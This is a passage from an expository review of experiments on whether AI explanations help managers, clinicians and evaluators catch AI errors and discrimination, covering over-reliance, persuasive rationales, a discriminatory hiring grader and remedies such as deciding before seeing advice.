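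Chan used a standard method to measure how much people valued the explanation. Each person stated the most they would pay for it, then bought it at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than their bid. People do best by bidding what the explanation is worth to them, because a lower bid could make them miss a bargain and a higher one could make them overpay.

Participants bid once with no other information. They then received a private note saying that the applicant's two-year employment gap was for an accredited training course, and bid again. The AI had learned from records in which a gap usually meant job loss, so it could easily have misjudged this gap.

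The note makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap is the main reason for half of all "high risk" labels, and that only 20% of people with that label normally repay, whatever the reason for the label. Without the note, a participant should predict default every time. The explanation couldn't change her prediction, so it is worth nothing to her.

Suppose that 80% of people repay if the AI marked them down for a gap that was really a training course. If the participant sees the note but no explanation, she can't tell whether the gap was the main reason for the label, and the chance of repayment is 50%. With the explanation, she can predict repayment if the gap was the main reason and default if it wasn't, and she will be right 80% of the time.

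Bids should therefore have gone up after the note, but they fell by 25.6%. People may have felt they now knew enough about the applicant. In a group that received a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fit together, bids rose by 23.7%.

The note always came second, so some of the fall in bids could be boredom or fading curiosity. Those can't explain all of it, because people who had the tutorial also bid twice and their bids went up. The tutorial could have raised bids partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying. Even so, the difference between the groups is large and suggests that people can use an explanation better once somebody shows them how.

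The hiring manager faces almost the same problem. If she knows that Applicant B was on maternity leave, she may think she already understands the gap and doesn't need the table. But she needs the table to find out whether the gap lowered the grade. Because the table doesn't show why B was away, she needs both the table and her knowledge of the leave to see that the 64 is unfair.

### A few seconds on each explanation

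People who open an explanation may not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out, supposedly to direct help to those who needed it most. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 211 also saw an explanation in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text.

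In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this stage. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. They wanted to identify people who weren't paying attention, but 87% missed the instruction.

These people's decisions suggest that they took the task seriously, although Spillner and colleagues first suspected they hadn't. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds, presumably because people slowed down for difficult cases. They also had little reason to read on to the hidden instruction, because it was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everybody had already chosen.

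Throughout, participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their first one. This saves time when the participant and the AI are both right, but it is dangerous if they share a bias. A manager who already doubts applicants with gaps will see that the grader also recommends A and will probably never reach the row that would have made her reconsider.

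Practising managers don't necessarily use explanations to check the AI. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who regularly draw up such plans. Some suggestions came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

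With these reasons on screen, the typical share of time people spent looking at the AI's advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But a manager would need to check the plan to find out that a reason was wrong. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions in both conditions, 4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and the plan was for a fictional ward.

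The same staff often misread a display of the AI's uncertainty. The forecasts appeared as a line inside a shaded band, and a wider band meant a less certain forecast. An information button explained this. When asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of patients' care needs, participants answered correctly only 41% of the time on average, compared with 88% when asked which days had the lowest forecast need. The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 without the bands.

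Even a bad recommendation may not prompt people to look at the explanation. In the simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians paid more attention to unsafe AI advice than to safe advice, but looked at the explanations no more than usual. They still stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, so they must have recognised at least some of them in other ways, such as through their own medical knowledge.

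### What 410 HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck (2025) ran the most relevant test of understanding for the hiring case in *Explained, yet misunderstood*. They showed 410 human-resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, based on a product already on the market. The original was confusing because it gave the top candidate an A grade, without explanation, despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below.

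Every manager assessed this plain dashboard first. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned them to see a version with one of three explanations:

- "Important features" showed which factors had influenced the result, but not how strongly.
- "What if?" was a counterfactual explanation.
- "Ranking criteria" described what the model considers important in general.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, understandable and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. All three explanations raised the average rating slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 points from about 3.

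Kalff and Simbeck also tested what the managers had understood. The managers answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". The table gives the average number of correct answers before and after Kalff and Simbeck added the explanation, grouped by the managers' AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI and ability to assess it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

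| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only one of the nine groups improved significantly, and four got significantly worse. The scores were also low. No group averaged more than 3.35 out of five, and random guessing among the three answers would average 1.67.

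The ranking criteria had the worst results. They reduced understanding at every level of literacy, although managers with medium or high literacy rated the dashboard more highly when it included them.

The one large improvement may be partly due to chance. The high-literacy managers who later saw the important features averaged only 1.98 correct answers on the plain dashboard, while the other two high-literacy groups averaged 2.29 and 2.48 on the same screen. If the first group's low score was due to chance, part of its gain would have happened without the explanation. But its final score was still the highest in the experiment, so the explanation probably did help.

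The falls are also a little uncertain. The plain dashboard always came first, and no group saw it twice, so some managers may have been tired by the second round. But tiredness alone wouldn't explain why the results differed so much between explanations.

"High literacy" here means that managers rated themselves highly on statements such as being able to explain how AI applications make decisions. In all three groups, these managers did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated themselves low. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence. An employer that has to support its staff's AI literacy under the EU AI Act would therefore learn little by asking managers how much they know, and would do better to give them a dashboard and ask questions about it.

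None of the managers had to choose whom to hire, so the experiment can't show whether the misunderstandings would have led to worse appointments. But the results are a reason to doubt that a manager who has read an explanation and likes it has understood it.

### How many managers say they can't follow their tools

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) gives some idea of how widespread the problem is at work. It reports on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Mid-level managers answered questions about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, for example by allocating shifts or setting targets. Some of these tools use AI, but others are much simpler.

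The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey in which 27% of managers who use algorithmic management tools say they have trouble following the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28% say it is unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong. Yet 60% say the tools have improved the quality of their own decisions, which they attribute to having more information, speed and autonomy.

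These answers are compatible, since a manager can benefit from a shift-planning tool she doesn't understand. The 60% figure only reflects opinion, though, and managers disagree about some of the tools' effects. Those in the United States commonly believe that the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase.

The 27% figure probably underestimates how many managers misunderstand their tools. It includes only managers who have noticed a problem, and many of the HR managers in Germany rated a dashboard more highly after an explanation had made them worse at reading it. On the other hand, the survey covers simple software as well as AI, and managers don't need a table of weights to understand a program that records when people clock in.

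## Whether explanations change how far people follow AI

A manager may follow the AI more often because it gives an explanation, even if they skim or misread it. In most experiments on this question, people who see explanations accept a few more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changes.

### How a small gain in accuracy can hide over-reliance

Suppose managers decide 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether to interview an applicant, and the AI is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a manager who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the case right.

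| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (out of 80) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (out of 20) | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (out of 20) | 6 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions (out of 100)** | **78** | **79** |

With explanations, the managers accept four more right recommendations and three more wrong ones, so they gain one correct decision. A company that tracked only accuracy would see a slight improvement and miss the rise in over-reliance from 70% to 85%. The managers now catch three of the AI's errors instead of six, so they are half as effective if the company employs them to catch errors.

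The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only 50 cases and the managers accepted the same percentages as before, they would make 60 correct decisions without explanations and 55 with them. Explanations would now look harmful, although the managers' behaviour hasn't changed. Researchers who set the AI's error rate therefore partly determine whether explanations seem to help.

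Acceptance rates include people who already agreed with the AI, so some researchers look only at changes of mind. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) count "positive consultations", when someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and "negative consultations", when someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

### What the early experiments found

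In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues on reoffending and income, the explanations were short if-then rules. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they recognised some of its errors, but the rules didn't significantly help them recognise more. Of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI: ten who saw only the predictions and four who also saw explanations.

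Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which gave people a better chance of improving on the AI. Explanations still made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was correct or incorrect, according to the summary by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found conditions under which explanations do reduce over-reliance. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer less work than solving the maze from scratch. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

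Few management decisions come with an explanation like that. The table of weights for Applicants A and B saves the manager little work, because to check the recommendation she would still have to read both CVs and think about what the job requires.

### What the pooled results show

In an early meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of experiments from nine articles to estimate average effects. They found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's recommendations had no significant further effect.

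Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on three times as many articles. People who received AI recommendations with explanations were more accurate than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) They were more accurate than people who received only the recommendations by 0.09 standard deviations. This second comparison, which covers 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of the explanations.

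Participants' accuracy in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point, much like the increase from 78 to 79 in the worked example. A researcher would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 in each, so a non-significant result from a single experiment of that size is weak evidence about whether explanations have a small effect.

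Even a benefit of 0.09 is probably an overestimate. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with a low risk. Feature attributions did slightly better than counterfactuals (0.11 against −0.02), but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

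Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the managers would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every AI recommendation. A company may still have good reasons to keep a manager involved, such as preventing discrimination, but it shouldn't assume that this makes decisions more accurate.

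These averages measure accuracy, so they can't show whether people are catching fewer of the AI's errors. Showing that requires experiments that report separately how people responded to right and wrong advice.

### Written rationales and rejected proposals

The experiment closest to a manager's work took place at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises and sorts through hundreds of applications a year. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real proposals should advance to the next round. Seventy-two evaluators were experts connected with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and the other 156 were volunteers from its wider community.

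The evaluators worked under three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and with the same recommendation plus a written rationale. Four human experts also judged the proposals, and the researchers used their judgments to decide when the AI was wrong.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary for executives of the newest version, reports that evaluators without AI made the same choice as the model 54% of the time. Agreement rose from this baseline to roughly 75% in both AI conditions, so the recommendation alone had a large influence.

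The rationales changed which recommendations people followed. Evaluators who read a rationale became especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, and some of those recommendations were wrong. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal the experts rated highly, evaluators overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale.

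The 40% figure is based on a small number of proposals, since the AI could have wrongly rejected only some of the 48. The experts' ratings are also opinions about early-stage projects, and nobody yet knows which ones would have succeeded. Still, this study is about as close as the research gets to the situation of the hiring manager, who has many applications, limited time and a fluent paragraph explaining why Applicant B is the riskier choice.

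The researchers' conclusions changed considerably between drafts. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focused on how often people followed the AI. Rationales made no significant difference for objective criteria, but for subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded similarly. In the mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

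The 2025 conference version describes a "paradox". People given AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than people working alone, but adding rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions. The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is more negative. It finds that bare recommendations improve decisions but recommendations with rationales do not. It says that rationales "suppress productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

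Readers could have concluded from the first draft that rationales encourage people to look harder, but they would conclude the opposite from the latest. The clicking result was always weak evidence that rationales encourage people to look harder, since people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find reasons to justify their disagreement. The finding that rationales make people more compliant appears in every version and is the safest to rely on.

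### Whether more persuasive writing has more effect

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations make people follow an AI more. Each of the 320 online participants judged 20 cases, either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. A quarter saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. The others also saw a rationale in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

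The text appeared word by word, and the answer buttons came up only when it was complete, which made the text harder to skip. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right, so they could notice that the AI made mistakes.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance did. Neutral rationales had the clearest effect, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more as the writing became more persuasive. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive rationales, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A vendor can therefore increase reliance with a plain paragraph of reasons, without writing manipulative text.

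In a further analysis, people who saw only the AI's predictions were fairly good at telling right ones from wrong ones. With rationales, people followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw bare predictions or neutral rationales, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results, but they agree with what happened at MIT Solve.

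People with relevant training may be harder to sway. In a study published in August 2026, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with AI help. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, rationales from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with rationales and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Lay people also found vague or generic rationales more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

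The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with rationales and 25.8% with the bare answer, but the difference was not significant. Rationales did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

In the early draft of the MIT Solve study, by contrast, experts were as easily influenced as volunteers. A likely reason is that physicians can check a rationale against the photograph and against years of patients whose diagnoses they eventually learned, while people who screen proposals for new ventures rarely learn what would have happened to the ones they rejected. Hiring managers are in the same position as the screeners, so their experience may protect them less than a physician's does.

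### Two experiments with used cars

In two experiments from 2026, online participants judged the prices of used cars, and the AI was much more accurate in one experiment than in the other.

Mishra and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 participants in which the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI combined one assessment based on a car's photographs with another based on its specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the final advice, and some received an explanation in words. Because the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two assessments agreed, agreement was not a reason to follow its advice.

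When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, whether or not it was right, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Explanations in words also made people follow the AI more regardless of whether it was correct, and people's accuracy improved. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it more often tends to improve accuracy even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

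Matschak and colleagues asked 200 participants to decide, with advice from an AI model, whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers corrupted some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw a feature attribution made with SHAP. Participants weren't told during the task whether their answers were correct.

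On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so changing their minds left them with 0.4 fewer correct answers out of twelve. Seeing explanations made little difference. The correlation between having explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people (p is about 0.14).

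The researchers nevertheless conclude, from a questionnaire participants completed after the task, that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either of these attitudes gave up more right answers. Once the analysis accounted for both attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer. The harmful effect through these attitudes was 0.43 standard deviations and the helpful effect was 0.26, for a net harm of 0.17.

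That 0.17 is the effect of feeling that the AI is transparent, and explanations increased this feeling by only 0.19. Multiplying the two gives a harm from the explanations of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is negligible. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because only the explanations were randomly assigned, and people who had just followed the AI several times may have decided afterwards that it must be competent. The experiment suggests possible reasons why people over-rely on AI, but it doesn't show that SHAP explanations make them do so.

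### When reasons helped

Some experiments have found that explanations help. Mishra and colleagues cite one in which people shown feature attributions followed more of the AI's correct advice and were no less likely to override its incorrect advice.

The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone and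 7.2 points higher than those given the plain diagnosis.

The 7.2 points are not all due to the explanation, because asking the model to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without. If every radiologist had copied the model, the group shown the reasoning would have scored five points higher than the group shown only the diagnosis. The radiologists didn't copy everything, so the better diagnoses probably account for less than five points, and the reasoning may well have contributed the rest. The difference between the two groups was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the radiologists' experience and skills (p = 0.081).

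Using the list of possible diagnoses was no better than working alone, even though the list contained plenty of reasons. The extra text didn't make up for the worse advice, as the model's first choice in these lists was right only 65% of the time.

### Why people follow explained advice more

Researchers have suggested four mechanisms, and each accounts for some of these results better than others.

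According to the first, people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they might gain. This explains why explanations helped with mazes, and possibly why they helped radiologists, who could look for each finding on the scan. It also explains why accuracy didn't improve when people guessed incomes, because a paragraph about why a married graduate probably earns a high salary gives them nothing to check. But if effort were all that mattered, a useless explanation wouldn't change people's behaviour, and participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues followed more wrong predictions after reading one.

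Persuasion can explain that, because people may treat a coherent story as evidence that the recommendation is right, and a language model can write a coherent story for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. At MIT Solve, Lane and colleagues found that agreement depended on how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the criteria. The weaker results for extreme persuasion also fit this explanation if coherence convinces people and forceful language doesn't.

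A third possibility is that explanations increase trust in the AI as a whole. A manager who has seen several sensible explanations may stop examining individual recommendations. This would increase reliance on both right and wrong advice, which is the most common pattern in these experiments. But this possibility doesn't explain why the rationales at MIT Solve affected rejections so much more than approvals.

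Shifted responsibility might explain the pattern. A written reason for rejecting a proposal gives the evaluator a defense if anyone complains. Rejection also commits no money, and the evaluator is unlikely to hear about a missed opportunity. Okoone reports that the researchers attribute the pattern to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. It is hard to separate these two explanations without an experiment that varies whether evaluators have to defend their decisions. The car-price experiment is a poor test of responsibility because nobody had to answer for a wrong price.

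The view that written rationales work by persuading people currently has the best support, because the MIT Solve team and Marusich and colleagues both randomly varied the text itself. The evidence for trust and responsibility comes mainly from questionnaires. The effort of checking is more useful for predicting when an explanation will help. On both the persuasion and checking accounts, the paragraph about Applicant B's lack of "continuity" is a bad explanation, because it reads well and contains nothing the manager can quickly verify.

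### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

The best-known remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing because it interrupts the habit of accepting the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions with 199 participants, in which people had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants rated the most effective versions worst. The measures also mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard.

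In the skin experiment, seeing an explanation before making their own assessment also increased people's reliance on the AI, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

Deciding first takes time. If the hiring manager needs ten minutes to judge each application properly and has forty of them, she will spend six hours and forty minutes before she sees any grades. The company could reduce this time by asking for an independent judgement only on borderline applications, or on a random sample.

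Asking managers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice does not solve the whole problem either. Participants in the study by Matschak and colleagues had to give an initial answer for every car, and they still gave up right answers for wrong ones. A manager's first judgement may also contain the same bias as the AI, and the AI's agreement will then only make the manager more certain.

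### Other remedies and what they cost

Some evidence supports telling people how sure the AI is. Marusich and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier experiment that information about a model's uncertainty improved decisions compared with its prediction alone. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence significantly helped people rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong, whereas text explanations and asking people to reflect on their own confidence had little effect. Displays of uncertainty need testing with the people who will use them, since the hospital staff who planned shifts with an AI often misread its uncertainty bands.

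Bo and colleagues (2025) tested several measures on people who answered logic questions with help from a language model. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

Changing an explanation's content may work better than adding a warning to it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when they had sources to consult. Contradictions and sources both give readers something to check. A vendor that edits out contradictions to make its explanations read smoothly could therefore be removing one of the few signs of a mistake.

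Another approach starts from the decision-maker's own criteria. Mishra and colleagues describe a system that asks people for their opinion on each aspect of a decision, then discusses the points where its assessment differs from theirs. People relied on the AI more appropriately with this system than with conventional explanations. The hiring manager might rate both applicants on experience, interview and education, then learn that the grader had marked B down for the employment gap, which she hadn't listed. This would take longer than reading a grade.

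Some designers would show explanations only at certain moments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting reasons when a person's trust is low, so that they don't dismiss good advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing an AI's separate assessments only when they conflict, and saying what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. The MIT Solve researchers suggest giving reasons both for and against each proposal, though their experiment didn't test this. The idea is appealing for hiring because the reasons for choosing Applicant B would have to include her better interview.

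To discourage people from shifting responsibility to the AI, Matschak and colleagues recommend reminding them that the final decision is theirs and making them justify accepting the AI's advice. They didn't test these measures either. Requiring a justification could easily backfire if managers can copy the AI's rationale.

None of this will help much if a manager has no reason to look for errors. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, the manager finds an error every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, finding an error takes her nearly 17 hours, and most people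 would give up well before then.

When errors are rare, a company can plant some to test its employees. Okoone recommends checking whether employees notice mistakes that the company introduced deliberately or already knows about. The logistics company could put twenty wrong recommendations into a practice set, show half its managers the rationales and the other half only the grades, and count how many mistakes each group catches. The test would take a few hours of the managers' time and show the company whether its explanations help before anyone like Applicant B depends on them.

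## Whether explanations make hiring, lending and parole decisions fairer

If explanations lead managers to follow an AI more often, they will also follow its discriminatory recommendations more often, unless the explanations reveal the discrimination and the managers act on it. The manager in the hiring case would have to recognise that the row on employment gaps reflected a maternity leave. In the largest experiment with professionals, the screen openly graded applicants on gender and nationality, so nobody had to spot a proxy. A notice also warned that relying on the grades could lead to discrimination.

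### A discriminatory AI with a warning

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) give the full account of the European Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They wanted the professionals' choices to affect real people, so they first recruited 528 applicants from the general public in Italy and Germany. The applicants did sums for five minutes and got 61 right on average. They also played a game in which a lender gave them 100 points, which grew to 300, and they chose how many to return. They returned 108 on average.

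Half the professionals worked in human resources and chose whom to hire for the sums. The other half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and their bonus was whatever the borrower had returned. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, who usually differed in gender or nationality. Among the professionals, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used software to support decisions. The team excluded about a third of the people who started the experiment because they failed questions about how it worked, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the results.

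Gaudeul and colleagues give this example of the screen for the discriminatory AI:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male (+ +) | Female (− −) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (+ +) | High (+ +) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| **Overall grade** | **+** | **−** |

The signs came from the explanation method LIME. Here gender puts the first applicant four steps ahead, nationality two and age one.

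Before they chose, the professionals read a notice about the AI. One group read that its grades included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The other group read that their AI minimised this effect, so relying on it would ensure that they did not discriminate. Both groups also saw a summary of the AI's preferences, in the same format as a table of their own, and the team told them they were free to ignore the grades.

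The professionals could interpret the output and reject it, which is about as much help as the hiring manager would get under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Few employers would show an explanation that marks "Female" with a minus sign, as a factor counting against an applicant.

The "fair" AI was fair in a limited sense. The team tried to correct for gender and nationality bias mathematically but couldn't protect both at once, so it removed those two inputs. The AI still used age, although EU law also restricts age discrimination in employment, and income, which could be a proxy for gender.

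### How the professionals chose

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over otherwise similar Italians. With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared, but the advantage for Germans didn't shrink. With the discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, the professionals discriminated against women, and their choices also shifted against Italians.

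Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning apparently didn't make them more cautious. But they didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software.

A weak influence can still do a lot of harm if it always favours the same group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman for a job, and a biased AI changes one choice in twenty, always in the man's favour. Fifty women would miss out on jobs they would otherwise have been offered. A manager who made 12 of these choices would have changed her mind less than once on average, and would reasonably say she had used her own judgement.

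The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the biased grades, because most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, whichever AI they used. But the models had been trained on these same 528 applicants, so their recommendations were probably better than they would have been for new applicants.

Beforehand, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Professionals who stated a preference for one group chose that group more often, with or without AI. This is why gender and nationality still affected decisions after they were removed from the AI.

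Another worry was that a fair AI might help a biased manager discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires the man unless the woman's work would be at least two points better. The woman's work would score 7 and the man's 6. With an accurate AI, the manager sees the one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

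The experiment found no sign of this. Stated preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups.

### Putting the company first

After the experiment, the team interviewed 13 of the professionals, who worked through sample choices while thinking aloud. They distinguished their own prejudices from their employer's and society's, but saw their role as representing the employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests above fairness.

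Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. The main experiment couldn't test it either, because the participants were choosing for their own bonus and no employer was involved. But the attitude suggests why a warning might not work in an office. A manager who reads that a grader uses gender may assume that the company knew this when it bought the grader. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they hold whoever told them to use it responsible.

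The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also wanted to know how their decisions turned out, since without feedback they couldn't judge themselves or the AI. They trusted AI to analyse data but doubted that it could rate an interview. The logistics company could meet the request for guidance with a written rule that managers must disregard any deduction for parental leave. The manager would then know whether they are allowed to reject the score of 64, which they can't learn from the table of weights.

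Everyone who had an AI saw both the detailed grades and the notice, so the results show that this disclosure was not enough to prevent discrimination, but they don't show what effect it had. The professionals might have discriminated more or less against women if they had seen only the overall grades.

### Judging fairness by the highlighted words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, included a group that received no explanations. They asked 600 online participants with no special training to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task, and the software they use for it can repeat stereotypes about who does which job.

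One group saw only the AI's answer. The other two also saw highlights on the words in the biography that most influenced the answer. One of these groups saw highlighted words relevant to the occupation, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife".

The AI's answers were the same in all three groups. It was right about eight people and wrong about six, and every error fitted the stereotype, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors. The AI with the relevant words was therefore exactly as biased in its results as the AI with the gendered words, but participants rated it much fairer, at 3.53 out of 5 compared with 2.54.

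These impressions are a poor guide to fairness because the highlighted words show what a model used, while the unfairness here was in whom its errors harmed. A vendor whose rationale mentions "continuity" would benefit from the same mistake.

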